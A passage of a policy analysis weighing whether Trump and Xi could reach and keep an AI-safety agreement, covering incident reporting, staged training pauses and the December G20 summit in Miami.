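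The case against expecting a deal rests on Trump's statements. Before the September summit he claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI as it is, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After Shenzhen he said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent supported him, saying that America must stay ahead and that its labs' lead is the best defence against Chinese models.

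Such positions can change. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Trump dismissed warnings about AI in September and hosted an AI accord within weeks. But the accord was voluntary, like everything else he has accepted on AI safety. For now he resembles the president in the model who is too hawkish to sign, at least when it comes to limits on frontier training. He seems more likely to agree to warnings and shared tests, because they let him keep racing.

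Xi would also have to be willing. He calls for human control more often than Trump does and doesn't face an election, so in Goldfien's terms he could take Gorbachev's role. But Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors and gave up more missiles than Reagan did, and Xi has offered nothing comparable on AI. A Chinese leader who suspects that the United States is trying to contain China also has good reason to wait for an American offer.

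### Keeping a deal

The September agreement is recorded in a fact sheet and a news report, and the Shenzhen promise is known only from a cabinet member's account of a conversation. Trump or his successor could abandon either without anyone's approval. Ratification offers limited protection, since Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote, accusing Russia of breaking it. Still, that treaty had lasted 31 years, while the United States stayed in the Iran deal, which was never ratified, for less than three.

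How much a change of president matters depends on what each side gives up, and when. Suppose China loses 3 units of value at the start of a deal by dismantling a project, then gains 1 for each year the deal lasts. Trump has about two years left. If his successor keeps the deal for a four-year term with probability *p*, China can expect to gain 2 + 4*p*, so it should join only if *p* is above 25 percent. If China could instead make a small concession each year and stop when the United States did, it would need much less confidence in the next president.

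A hotline agreement is easy to keep because it costs little and neither side loses much if the other stops using the line. A pause in frontier training is harder to keep, since a country that falls behind may not catch up. Negotiators could divide the pause into short periods and renew it only after inspectors had checked the previous period. This would protect each side against a change of government in the other, but would also give opponents in Washington a chance to end the deal at every renewal.

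### The Miami meeting

Trump and Xi have another chance to put an agreement in writing at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) ("Trump said that Xi Jinping will attend the G20 summit in Miami"). It would be their fourth meeting of the year.

AI may not get much time, because the agenda stresses deregulation, energy and new technology, and Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump and Xi also have to settle their unfinished tariff cuts and decide whether to extend the trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip restrictions and the changing politics in Washington as further threats to the thaw.

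If the two governments published a definition of an AI incident and a deadline for reporting one, each could hold the other to them, while a fourth declaration that people should control AI would add little. Trump could agree to the definition and deadline without slowing any American laboratory.
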